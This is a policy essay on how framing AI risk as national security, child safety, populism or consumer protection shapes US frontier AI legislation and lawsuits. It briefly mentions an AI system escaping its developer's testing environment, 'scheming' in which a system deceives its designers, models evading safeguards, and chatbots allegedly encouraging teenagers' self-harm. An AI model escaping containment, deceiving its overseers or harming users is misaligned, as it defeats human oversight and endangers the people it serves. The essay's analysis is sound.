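# Child safety, populist and consumer protection framing as alternatives to national security framing in AI regulation

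## Frames, coalitions and frontier safety rules

People who want the United States to regulate artificial intelligence disagree about why. Advocates of rules for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, have often presented AI as a national security matter, warning that a hostile state might steal a model or a terrorist might use one to build a weapon. Other campaigners start from harm to children, distrust of large technology firms, or the principle that a seller must not deceive or injure a buyer. These arguments helped defeat a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

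A senator who wants AI developers to test dangerous models before releasing them has to choose how to frame the problem. The frame largely determines who joins the coalition, which committee acts and which law the bill works through.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) divides American AI politics into six camps. The AI Safety camp fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for frontier developers. The AI Populists think the problem is who controls AI, and they want to make taking AI-industry money a political liability. That goal makes a joint campaign awkward, because Public First, a political network on the AI Safety side, took $40 million from Anthropic, a frontier developer.

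Congressional committees divide work by subject, and some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes pending proposals that would give authority to different agencies. One would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, and another would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a shutdown power.

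The framing of an AI risk can even determine whether the states or the federal government writes the law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give the federal government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

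### What a frame does

Communication scholars call this kind of naming "framing". This discussion uses the definition in Entman's *Framing* (1993), in which a communicator selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, and so promotes one reading of it. A complete frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which treated certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their aggression as the moral wrong and US support for the other side as the remedy.

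Wording alone can greatly change people's choices. Entman describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked subjects to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safe option read "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when the same option read "400 people will die". Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, which matters for legislation. The experiment also showed each group only one wording, whereas in a legislative debate a senator's opponents offer competing ones.

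A single bill can illustrate all four functions. In September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Here is how four advocates might present the bill.

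| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security | A model helps someone build a weapon or attack infrastructure | Foreign adversaries and terrorists | The state must defend its citizens | Classified government testing |
| Child safety | A chatbot harms a minor who trusts it | A company that released it without care | Adults owe children protection | Tests for harm to minors before release |
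| Populist | Ordinary people lose jobs and liberties | Large technology firms that nobody checks | Firms have put themselves above the public | Make the firms open their systems to inspection |
| Consumer protection | An unsafe product reaches the market | A seller that skipped basic testing | A seller must not injure buyers | No sale until the product has gone through testing |

The sponsors used most of this language themselves. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley attacked "Big Tech companies" and also listed national security, civil liberties and labour protections, while Blumenthal complained about companies that rushed unsafe products to market. The bill text also supports direct framing, meaning an argument based on catastrophe itself. It lists loss of control and "scheming behavior",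 in which a system deceives its designers, among "adverse AI incidents", and it would require the department to assess existential threats to humanity.

The child safety row fits worst, because minors appear nowhere in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Reason (2025) reported the bill in the same article as another Hawley bill, the AI LEAD Act, and two lawsuits over teenagers who took their own lives after forming intimate attachments to chatbots. But to address the parents' concerns, a testing programme would need a different list of incidents and probably public results, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for classified ones. Entman makes the general point that frames work by what they leave out, and in a statute the omission leaves a gap in the law.

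Opponents of regulation can also use security language. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) contrasted the bill with White House warnings that regulation could hamper American competition with China. A senator who argues that AI matters for national strength accepts the premise of that objection.

### Federal law, state law and four kinds of instrument

US states have a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare, while Congress legislates under the powers the Constitution gives it, including power over interstate commerce. Where valid federal law and state law conflict, federal law displaces state law, which lawyers call preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a primer for Congress, explains that preemption can be express, where a federal statute or regulation contains preemptive wording, or implied. Courts find implied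 preemption when federal regulation fills a whole field, as with nuclear safety; when nobody could obey both laws; or when a state law obstructs a federal purpose. Congress can also write a savings clause that preserves specified classes of state law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this preemption clause targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and preserves laws that protect minors. A state duty's survival could therefore depend on whether it was written as child protection or as catastrophic risk disclosure. In November Trahan proposed floor preemption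 instead, which would override weaker state rules but keep more protective ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes.

All of that concerns statutes, which Congress passes and which bind companies directly. Much federal AI policy since 2025 has taken weaker forms.

Executive Order 14365, a presidential instruction to federal agencies issued in December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws. It also cut states with "onerous" laws off from certain federal broadband money. The order could not block state laws as the moratorium would have. IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* noted that it neither invalidated them nor made them easier to challenge in court. An executive order can preempt state law only if it rests on a power the president already has under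 a statute or the Constitution, as Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) explains.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, sought comment on a proposed statement of its view that federal law impliedly preempts state laws such as Colorado's AI Act to the extent that they conflict with a federal scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Sehgal (2026), in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for Vermont's legislature, had already asked whether the commission's power over unfair and deceptive acts displaces state AI laws, and answered "Probably not". The objection has a firm basis because an agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has delegated to it, but a court would have to decide whether Congress has done so here.

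A voluntary agreement binds a company only as far as the company consents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted organisations because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS argues that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to limit the release. This may be slightly too strong, because in June the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from Mythos. The government therefore had some legal control over access, but no general power to make a developer test a model and wait for the result.

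### Five grades of frontier safety provision

A frontier safety provision is a legal duty on frontier developers aimed at severe, large-scale risks. These duties differ greatly in strength, and a useful way to rank them is by how much discretion they leave the developer over whether to release a model.

1. Published safety plans. The developer writes down which severe risks it looks for, how it assesses them and what it will do about them, and publishes the document, usually with redactions. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal from Anthropic, and found this duty in every one.
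2. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The developer must tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong, and employees may warn them without retaliation. Deadlines vary: California's law typically allows 15 days, or 24 hours where someone faces imminent death or serious injury.
3. Independent audit. An outsider checks the developer's work. The check may cover only whether the company followed its own plan, or also whether the plan is any good. The FRONTIER Act has both: an annual compliance audit for large developers and, for the very largest, a licensed verifier that judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough. Under the bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier must report at least every six months.
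4. Required testing before release. The developer must put the model through prescribed tests before anyone outside the company can use it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is the clearest American example.
5. Power to block or halt release. A public authority can keep a model off the market or withdraw it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, by a provisional order that expires after 45 days or a final order that expires after 90 and needs a fresh finding for renewal.

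The Hawley–Blumenthal bill belongs with required testing on this scale, although its penalty is a ban on deployment. A developer may deploy once it takes part in the programme and supplies what the department requests. The department then writes a report on the risks, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives officials no power to refuse, so a company could release a model that did badly. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described the bill as prohibiting deployment until a model meets required safety criteria, and Reason wrote of "testing and approval". Both descriptions are stronger than the bill's text.

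A legislature also need not adopt the grades in order. The FRONTIER Act includes plans, incident reports, audits and an emergency power to halt, but no compulsory government test before release. Without such a test, use of the emergency power depends on someone noticing the danger by other means, which under the bill are mostly the developer's own reports and the outside verifier.

### Two yardsticks, and bills with several frames

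The first measure of a frame is its reach, meaning the highest of the five grades at which it gets governments to adopt provisions. Popularity matters only if it helps achieve this, since a popular frame might produce nothing beyond a warning label.

The other yardstick is durability, meaning whether a policy stays in force with its substance intact after governments or priorities change. Colorado, for example, still has an AI law, but in May 2026 its governor signed a replacement for the 2024 act, and EPIC said the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements. Some policies are also written to expire, such as the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The two yardsticks can easily conflict, because a voluntary agreement may get a model tested before release this year but lapse the next, while a modest disclosure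 statute may last for decades.

Applying either yardstick to a frame requires knowing that the frame was responsible for the result, which is hard because most bills carry several frames at once. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte promised protection from catastrophic risk and continued American leadership. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, praised the bill for leaving startups alone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, spoke of staying ahead of adversaries and pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". If the bill passes, each of them could credit their own argument, though the AI system's escape might have mattered more than any of those arguments.

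It is also hard to tell whether framing caused a provision to fail. CSIS thinks industry opposition probably explains why legislators dropped duties to withhold high-risk models, such as the ban in an early version of New York's frontier law. A weak statute may therefore reflect lobbying that would have defeated the same provision under any framing. Election results are hard to attribute to framing too. Gage warns that most of the candidates whom AI Populist groups helped to defeat in 2026 were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Survey experiments avoid some of these problems by changing the wording while holding the policy fixed, but they measure poll responses, and a committee chair who wants to protect a jurisdiction may respond to other considerations.

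## The case for national security framing

Supporters of national security framing point out that governments already employ people to deal with threats much like the severe risks of AI. Intelligence officers watch for foreign theft of technology, and weapons scientists know which steps in building a bomb are hard, while a state consumer protection office has neither kind of expert. A reader commenting on Leicht's essay *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* argues that AI safety is about what harm we might do to others, whereas AI security is about "What harm might be done to us?", and that only the second question gets states to cooperate.

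Loss of control fits this account less well, because the danger comes from the developer's own product and need not involve an enemy. A Senate bill suggests a way around this by in effect treating the model like a trusted employee who turns on their employer, a threat for which security agencies have long had procedures. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. Companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to tell the department who can access their model weights and report any theft of the weights within 72 hours. They would also have to disclose past cases of a model evading its safeguards or acting without prompting, and report worrying new behaviour within seven days of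 finding it material.

This rule counts as incident reporting on the five-grade scale, and it applies only through contracts. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks and left out Anthropic, after a dispute over military uses of its models. A developer that loses or refuses such work could fall outside the rule.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) measures how far security and safety policies overlap. It scores texts from 0 to 100 by how closely their language matches a written description of each theme. The US defence authorisation act scored 60 on national security and 53 on safety and security. The EU AI Act scored 53 on national security and 61 on safety and security. Some of this overlap comes from the method, because both descriptions give weight to cybersecurity. The scores are therefore better evidence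 of overlap on cyberattacks than on weapons or loss of control.

### Speed, secrecy and votes

The executive branch can often act on a security threat with powers it already holds. In November 2026 lawmakers were still negotiating a bill that would, among other things, stop Chinese AI developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on that loophole on 16 November. The June restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model also needed no new statute.

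An evaluator can't judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear device without knowing the right answer, and much of that knowledge is classified. Supporters of national security framing conclude that only a government body with cleared staff can run some of the most important tests. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill fits this reasoning, since it gives testing to the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because private firms employ many of the best specialists.

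Security measures also have a legislative vehicle that other AI bills lack, the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and authorises spending levels. Congress has passed one for 65 consecutive years, according to Goss's *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. The fiscal 2026 act passed the House by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) found nearly three times as many AI measures in it as in its predecessor. A president who dislikes one clause cannot easily veto the whole act. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump wants the defence spending and the money for the Iran war, so he will have to sign almost anything that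 comes with them. Opponents of regulation can also use the act, and in 2025 some tried to add preemption of state AI laws to it.

Under a national security framing, hawks in both parties can support the same clause for their own reasons. In November 2026, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both backed adding chip export limits to the defence bill.

Leicht doubts that AI safety advocates can join this coalition merely by changing their vocabulary. He says that in 2023 they made a national security case to conservatives and a case against big technology firms to liberals. He thinks this stopped working once politicians came to see AI safety as a Biden-era form of tech regulation. In his view, renaming the same agenda "AI security" would fool nobody unless advocates also changed what they asked for. Leicht wrote before the AI incidents of 2026, and he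 allowed that serious accidents might shift the politics. But he also asks what advocates would give up, and suggests their worry about "securitisation" as one possibility.

### Securitisation theory

The term comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treat security as a status that people give an issue by talking about it in a certain way. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the steps. A securitising actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that a "referent object" faces a threat to its existence. This object is often the state, but can also be an economy, a religious community or the climate. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the actor is allowed to use emergency measures that the normal rules would forbid. Otherwise, the actor has made only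 a "securitising move".

Securitisation theory sorts issues into three levels. Most political actors ignore a non-political issue. A politicised issue goes through ordinary debate, budgets and legislation. Securitisation takes an issue "beyond the established rules of the game", as Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde put it. An issue's level does not necessarily match the harm it does. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorism does, although governments used terrorism after 2001 to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

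This explains both the speed and the drawback of the security frame. Hearings, public comment and court challenges take time, and an emergency gives officials a reason to skip them. But outsiders depend on these procedures to find out what a government is doing and to object. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to artificial general intelligence, points out that security bodies can classify information and decide who takes part in strategic AI programmes. If a classified test found that a model was dangerous, the public might never learn the result, or whether officials let the company release the model anyway.

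*High vs. Low AGI* also argues that an abstract danger is easier to securitise because people have little direct experience to set against it, which would make advanced AI a good candidate. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, go further and treat warnings of existential risk from AI as securitising moves themselves. Advocates of direct framing may therefore be asking for emergency politics even if they never mention China.

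Guo and Zhang also give a reason to doubt that alarm leads to strong rules. They built networks of the terms that appear close together in official AI policy texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. In the EU network, the most influential term was "conformity assessment", the procedure for certifying a product before sale. In the American network, the most connected term was "risk", and the influential terms were sectors such as education, employment and finance. They conclude that each government turned its concern about AI into the kind of regulation it already practised. Their American texts include Biden's 2023 executive order, so the result may not apply to policy under Trump. Still, a senator who persuades colleagues that AI threatens the country's survival could end up with another voluntary risk framework.

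Critics of securitisation theory argue that some dangers deserve emergency treatment, usually citing climate change. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe within a few years can make the same argument about AI. But in the United States, most AI measures have so far gone through ordinary bills or powers that Congress had already delegated. AI is closer to a heavily politicised issue than to a fully securitised one, so advocates have gained only some of the speed that the theory predicts.

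### The race with China

The main objection to security framing is that it gives opponents of regulation their best argument, which is that rules would slow the United States in a race with China.

Trump, whose administration had supported the moratorium, made this argument in December 2025, the month he signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. He wrote on Truth Social that America was "beating ALL COUNTRIES" but would not stay ahead for long if 50 states had a say in rules and approvals. Industry groups use milder language. In March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said the White House framework "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", according to Broadband Breakfast. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced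 in 2025, of which 131 became law. It warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment" when it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a 2026 bill.

CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This is weak evidence about the AI race. About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Even if it is right, a country whose businesses adopt AI quickly does not necessarily build the strongest models.

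The argument also works against rules that are not about AI models at all. In December 2026 Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, which his officials say will allow more data centres. He presented it as a way to compete with China, as Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reports. It shortens the time for challenging projects on environmental grounds and limits who can sue. (It also requires new data centres to plan for the cost of the extra power they use.)

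The usual reply is that safety rules and a technological lead are compatible. Banks defends his reporting bill on this ground, saying it would help the Pentagon stop insider threats and "maintain America's critical AI advantage". His reasoning is sound up to a point, because a lead in models is worth little if a rival can copy the weights. Export controls can widen the lead by slowing the competitor, without placing any duty on American developers of AI models. A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members, also wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, though stating both aims does not show that they are compatible.

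Whether safety rules fit within America's lead over China depends mostly on how much delay they cause compared with the size of that lead. Suppose American developers were six months ahead. Publishing a safety plan would take staff time but cause almost no delay, and a two-week test before release would use up a small part of the lead. A power to hold a model back until officials were satisfied could use up all of it. The argument that the lead leaves room for safety rules is therefore most convincing for the weakest frontier safety provisions and least convincing for the strongest, which seriously limits the security frame. An advocate can still argue that losing control of a model would be worse than losing the lead, but that argument relies on the risk of catastrophe, and a listener who cares mainly about beating China may not accept it.

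Supporters of the race argument have not applied it consistently either. In the same month that Trump warned of losing the race, his administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 processors to approved Chinese customers.

### Chip limits in the fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress's response to those sales is a current example of the kind of legislation that the security frame advances most easily. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that by July 2026 three bipartisan bills were on course to be included in the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. China's embassy objected to "inserting negative content about China" and warned of disruption to supply chains.

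Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes what the bills had become by early December:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation beyond the H200. It would also restrict remote access to such chips in overseas data centres. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described an updated draft as a permanent ban.
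- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a location tracker or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. US officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply controls to foreign firms such as ASML of the Netherlands. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China into a requirement to get American permission.

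The GAIN AI Act, also from Banks and also framed around security, had failed at the same stage a year earlier. It would have let American companies buy advanced chips before any were sold to China. The Senate included it in its defence bill, but Nvidia, backed by the White House, successfully lobbied to have it removed when the two chambers reconciled their versions. The sponsor and the frame were the same in both years, so the frame alone cannot explain why the bills fared better in 2026.

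On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last negotiator to approve the three measures. That took the bills past the stage at which the GAIN AI Act had failed. As of Eastland's report, which relied on anonymous sources for its account of the negotiations, Congress had not published or voted on the final text. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Marketplace that there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures before Congress would pass.

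None of the three contains a frontier safety provision. They would restrict what American and allied companies may sell to China, but would not require American developers to test a model before releasing it.

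## The case for child safety framing

Child safety campaigners, unlike the sponsors of the chip bills, want developers to test AI before release, at least in products that children use. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* interviews Danny Weiss, chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for parents. He says the focus on children has made safety part of an AI debate that was otherwise about how to beat China.

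The campaign's most obvious advantage is that senators can invite victims' parents to hearings, which they cannot do for a hypothetical harm such as an engineered pandemic. On 30 April 2026 Maria Raine and Megan Garcia, who each lost a teenage son to suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, watched the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approve the GUARD Act, a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. More than 400 parents had written to the committee to urge action, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology firms.

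Support also crosses parties. Senator Warner's office (2026) lists Republicans Josh Hawley and Katie Britt as sponsors alongside Democrats Mark Warner, Richard Blumenthal and Chris Murphy. Polls find that large majorities support protecting children from AI. Leicht's warning that politicians see AI safety as Biden-era tech regulation hardly applies to a bill that Hawley leads. Many legislators also think they waited too long to regulate social media. Blumenthal told the committee that he was "done with 'trust us'" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*).

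### The car seat analogy

Campaigners also argue that a duty to test products for children would create a system for finding other dangers. Weiss compares AI models to car seats. He says anyone who builds a new car seat for children has to test it, and if the child flies through the car window, nobody can use that seat.

The comparison with crash tests supports a rule requiring tests before deployment. Buyers cannot judge the product by looking at it, so testers reproduce the relevant accident before it goes on sale, and a bad result keeps it off the market. A lawsuit begins only after someone has been hurt. The comparison also makes the demand sound ordinary, since few people regard crash tests as an attack on innovation.

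The car seat analogy fits chatbots less well in two respects. A crash is a short, well-defined event, while a chatbot can behave properly in a brief test and badly after months of conversation with a lonely teenager. The company can also change the model after the test. An auditor would need to simulate long relationships and repeat the work after major updates. The analogy also does not quite support government approval, because American car seat makers certify their own products against a federal standard and regulators check samples later.

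Weiss thinks that broad testing of this kind could also help with the risks of biological and nuclear weapons and loss of control, because the tester would ask what harm a product can do and how to stop it. An auditor's right to examine a model, a duty to keep records and an agency that reads the reports would be useful whatever the danger, but different dangers would need different tests. Someone who can tell whether a chatbot flirts with 13-year-olds may not be able to tell whether its chemistry answers would help make a nerve agent. A child safety law could therefore make a later frontier law easier to write and enforce, but a legislature would still have to add the second set of tests.

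How much carries over also depends on what the auditor examines. A chatbot product is a trained model plus what the company adds to it, such as content filters, parental controls and age limits. The same model may also serve programmers, banks and other companies' apps. A test of the model itself could matter to all of those users, but a filter on the children's version doesn't affect them.

Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, told Transformer that a legislature can regulate the harms a product causes or the process by which a company makes it. A rule about harms might forbid sexual conversations with minors. A rule about process might require the company to look for ways its product could injure someone, reduce those risks and show how it did so. Livingstone prefers the process approach, usually called safety by design, because it also covers risks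 that nobody has thought of yet. She adds that adults are just as vulnerable as children to flattery and manipulation.

A process duty, which requires companies to look for dangers to children, can cover newly discovered dangers that a list of harms leaves out. But it is also vaguer than a list, and a company may reasonably ask how much it has to look to comply.

### The chatbot lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to AI characters, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. She also sued the company's two founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February, and she alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and prompted him to kill himself.

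In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. Other plaintiffs could cite the ruling, but it did not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed it. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the product was defective. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases.

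Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who first used ChatGPT for homework, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is ongoing, for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which can make a seller liable for a defective product even if it took care. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their further claim that OpenAI blocked users requesting copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm. That claim concerns a filter, so OpenAI could address it without changing the underlying model.

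OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 filing, it said the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports.

The courts have so far dealt mostly with procedure. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge was in place (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits. Lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still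 described OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

State attorneys general are suing as well as families. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Arkansas and Nebraska, filed separate suits against OpenAI, using the same lawyers. Many of their claims are similar to those Meta settled in August, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

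One of the newer lawsuits by families asks for something close to Weiss's car seat rule. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the Lebanese boy's parents want the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until its safety has been independently verified. Such an order would require testing before use, though only for use by children.

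### California's safety audit

California's legislature has come closest to writing the car seat rule into law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, introduced AB 1064, the LEAD for Kids Act, in February 2025. Transformer reports that the original version would have required AI model makers to put their products through a safety audit.

The bill no longer included that audit when the legislature passed it in September. The final text, which Weiss calls "watered-down", covered companion chatbots, which simulate a humanlike relationship. It barred companies from offering these chatbots to children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

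The new version covered less but was harsher in one way. To pass a test of foreseeable capability, a company has to rule a behaviour out, whereas an audit can end with a list of repairs. Since a language model can produce almost any text if a user prompts it the right way, a cautious company lawyer might never approve a release.

Industry groups raised this kind of objection. In a veto request that September, CCIA (2025) and its allies acknowledged that amendments had generally improved the bill but complained of vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, saying that it might unintentionally ban minors from using conversational AI altogether. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* blamed lobbying. Lobbying probably mattered, but Newsom's reading of the final text was fair. The amendments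 had removed the part most useful for frontier safety and had not persuaded him to sign the bill.

Hours before the veto, Newsom signed a milder bill, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243. It requires chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human, every three hours if the user is a minor. Companies must also have a protocol to prevent self-harm content and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, as Newsday reports. A company could meet these duties with pop-up messages and a filter.

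Within a week or so, Common Sense Media tried to bypass the governor by filing a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed the bill, had a competing measure. In January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals. The joint version kept independent safety audits but dropped private citizens' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

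Other campaigners distrusted the deal. Common Cause (2026) and other child safety and accountability groups argued in a letter to legislators that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer protections. OpenAI had an interest in such an exemption because families were suing it at the time.

The audit requirement became law through the legislature instead, when Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Lawmakers called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child safety audits, assess risks every year, follow crisis protocols and tell parents when a child turns off safety settings. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* says no other state requires such audits. The law also limits young users' time and restricts targeted advertising, according to Jefferson Public Radio's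 *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). OpenAI publicly supported the law.

This is good evidence for the child safety frame. An independent audit is the third of the five grades of frontier safety provision, and California required one for chatbots within a year of a veto. But Adam's Law covers harm to children and places its duties on the companion's operator, so if a start-up builds a companion on a larger company's model, the start-up is responsible for the audit. Utah's HB 286 tried to connect child safety to catastrophic risk, which California did not do, by proposing child protection plans and catastrophic risk plans in one bill.

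NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that bills in Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon, Washington and elsewhere largely followed SB 243, the milder law, often with heavy industry involvement. Some state laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. Legislators who want to be seen protecting children can vote for such a bill as easily as for a strict one.

### The GUARD Act

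The federal GUARD Act, which Hawley introduced in October 2025, would go further than California in keeping children away from companions and less far in testing them. It has four main duties:

- Companies may not provide AI companions to minors.
- Chatbots must tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials.
- Companies face criminal penalties if their chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or others.
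- Chatbots must verify users' ages. Medill describes this duty as applying to all chatbots, which would make it much broader than the ban on companions.

The bill would leave states free to add their own protections. The Judiciary Committee voted 22 to 0 to send it to the Senate floor. It will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The measures differ in whether they reach the model or only a product that uses it.

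| Measure | Outcome | Effect on the underlying model | Duties on companion products and age checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064, original version | Legislators removed the audit in 2025 | Direct: model makers' products need a safety audit | The aim is to protect children |
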